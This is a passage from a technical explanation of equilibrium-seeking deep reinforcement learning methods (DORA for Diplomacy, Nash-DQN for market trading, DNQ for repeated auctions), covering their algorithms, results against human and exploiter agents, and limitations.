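where σ is now an approximate equilibrium at s itself. A DQN can learn from recorded transitions alone, but DORA needs an exact simulator that it can query about moves nobody has made. With random transitions, it would also have to average over the possible next states.

To choose which cells to compute, DORA uses another network that proposes promising actions. Training proceeds as follows:

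1. The proposal network samples 250 actions for each player, and DORA keeps the 50 most likely.
2. DORA evaluates the resulting joint actions with the simulator and the value network. With two players, this gives a 50 × 50 table.
3. It approximates an equilibrium of this small game by regret matching.
4. It searches for actions missing from the table, adds any that improve on the equilibrium, and solves the game again.
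5. Each player draws its action from the equilibrium, or takes a random candidate 10 per cent of the time.
6. The value network learns the target above, and the proposal network learns to imitate σ.

An action's regret is how much more a player would have earned so far by always choosing it. Regret matching repeatedly picks actions with probability proportional to their positive regret, for 256 rounds here. The average strategy approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but this isn't guaranteed in other games, where the result can depend on chance. For example, if both players in the attack game happen to pick north in the first round, only north has positive regret for either of them, and the basic version plays north from then on.

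Step 4 adapts a method called double oracle, which repeatedly adds each player's best response to a small game. DORA cannot check every action, so it tests 1,000 variations on its current candidates, made by changing the orders of neighbouring units. This search matters because the candidates can omit important actions. In a game between France and Austria, for example, an earlier version of the agent assigned a high value to a French position because its table lacked the only two Austrian actions that could trap a French army. Human opponents quickly found these actions, but random sampling would almost never have found them among Austria's more than four million valid actions.

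A game's value can also be too high because the opponent's minimum covers only the columns in the table, which may not include the best reply. The search reduces this error but reintroduces another, because picking the best of 1,000 estimated values favours positive errors. DORA adds an action only if its estimated gain exceeds 0.04, which filters out small errors. Bakhtin and colleagues did not measure how much bias remains.

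### Beating experts while remaining exploitable

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player variant, France against Austria, where equilibrium selection is not a problem because the game is zero-sum. They proved that an exact tabular version of DORA that considers all legal actions converges to equilibrium values in this setting. Training took about a week on 192 GPUs.

Five leading players of this variant, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, usually the harder side. Its overall score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck in its own random choices. In a separate comparison, the search for missing actions raised the agent's Elo rating, a measure based on wins and losses, from 927 to 956 when the search tried random actions and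 to 1,023 when it modified good ones.

DORA was nevertheless far from equilibrium. An exploiter that started from DORA's own networks and trained against it won 90.5 per cent of games. Running the search for missing actions during play reduced the exploiter's win rate only to 85.8 per cent. A generic exploiter, which treated DORA as part of the environment, won 77 per cent. If Bakhtin and colleagues had used only a generic exploiter, as much of the work on two-player Atari did, they would have considerably underestimated DORA's weakness.

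### Seven players and incompatible conventions

With seven players and 50 candidate actions each, a full table would have about 780 billion cells, so DORA estimates expected values from sampled joint actions. The total score in Diplomacy is fixed, but this does not give the game a single value, because two players can both gain at a third's expense.

In the seven-player tests, one agent played against six copies of another. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds an equilibrium search to a network trained on those games. Bakhtin and colleagues also used DORA's value target to train a human-initialised agent, which started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained proposals in its training games. The table shows the single agent's average score in per cent. Equally good agents would each score 14.3.

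| Single agent | Against six DipNet | Against six SearchBot | Against six DORA | Against six human-initialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-initialised | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

Whether DORA or SearchBot is better depends on who else is playing. A single SearchBot scores almost nothing against six DORAs, but a single DORA also scores below the 14.3% average against six SearchBots. A difference in strength alone cannot explain both results.

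Two DORA agents that differed only in their random seeds also scored poorly against each other. One scored 7.5 per cent against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2 per cent in the reverse match. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the two runs settled on different equilibria. In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so a group can settle on one of several equally good conventions, and an outsider who follows a different one will have trouble coordinating with the group.

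The results clearly show incompatible ways of playing, but they don't show that each is an equilibrium. Nobody trained an exploiter against six DORAs, and training exploiters in the two-player game had revealed large weaknesses. With only two seeds, we also can't tell how many conventions self-play would produce.

Further training of the human-initialised agent supports the explanation based on conventions. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000. When the proposals used in training games were also free to change, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5 per cent instead of 34.3. Starting from human play thus acts as a selection rule whose effect weakens as training continues.

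### Building the equilibrium into the network

Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal (2019), in *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria*, avoid the solver by restricting the form of the action values. Their Nash-DQN, unrelated to the zero-sum algorithm tested on Atari, is for continuous actions, such as how fast to buy or sell an asset. For two players with one number each, u₁ and u₂, player 1's action value is

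Q₁ = V₁ − p(u₁ − μ₁)² − 2q(u₁ − μ₁)(u₂ − μ₂) − k(u₂ − μ₂)² + ψ(u₂ − μ₂).

Networks compute V₁, μ₁, μ₂ and the coefficients from the state, and p must be positive. If player 2 plays μ₂, every term that contains u₂ − μ₂ disappears. What remains is V₁ − p(u₁ − μ₁)², which is highest at u₁ = μ₁. Player 2's values have the same form, so (μ₁, μ₂) is an equilibrium and its payoffs are V₁ and V₂. The target is simply

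yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Vᵢ(s′).

All the players share one network, so they cannot back up different equilibria. But the formula usually allows only one equilibrium per state, so it cannot represent two separate good conventions with bad outcomes between them, as in the attack game. It also does not rule out maximisation bias. With a single player, Vᵢ is the peak of a fitted curve, and the peak of a noisy curve is too high on average, although a smooth fit averages out some of the errors.

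Casgrain and colleagues tested Nash-DQN on a simulated market in which five traders affect the price of one asset. It learned almost the same policy as fictitious play, which repeatedly trains a best response to the other traders. Each round of fictitious play took about as much computation as all of Nash-DQN's training. Replacing one trader's policy with the other method's did not significantly change average rewards. This is weaker evidence of equilibrium than a failed attempt to exploit the policy would be, because both methods could share a weakness.

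### An equilibrium in the policy target only

In DNQ, the 2026 method for repeated auctions, the equilibrium does not enter the value target at all, because the critic predicts only who wins the current auction. A solver computes equilibrium strategies σᵢ from the predicted payoffs, and each bidder's policy network πᵢ learns to imitate them by minimising the KL divergence

Σₐ σᵢ(a) log[ σᵢ(a)/πᵢ(a) ].

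Errors in the solution therefore affect how the agents bid, and so which data they collect, but bootstrapping does not compound them.

When the exact version of DNQ has a complete payoff table for three or more bidders, it searches only for pure equilibria. If it finds several, it averages them. In the attack game, each player would then choose north half the time, which is not an equilibrium and earns each player 1.25. If there is no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies, DNQ generates no policy target for that state, so the policy gets no direct training in states where mixing is essential. The pairwise version uses mixed strategies, but their average may not be an equilibrium of the full game.

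Xie and colleagues found that, with three bidders, the exact version took about three times as long to train as the pairwise version and had a lower prediction error. With four bidders, the exact version's error fell from 0.41 to 0.13, and the pairwise version's fell from 0.65 to 0.10.

These errors can't be compared directly, because the exact critic predicts 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else, while the pairwise critic predicts 1, 0 or −1 for each pair. With four bidders, a critic that made the same prediction for every input could reach an error of about 0.19 on the exact task and 0.5 on the pairwise task. Relative to these baselines, the pairwise critic had learned much more than the exact one.

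Both versions learned to spend most of their budgets. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of effective bidding, but we would also expect high spending from agents that ignore later auctions. A bidder with a budget of 10 whose rivals have at most 3 could win with a bid of 4 and save 6, yet the critic's targets give bids of 4 and 10 the same payoff.
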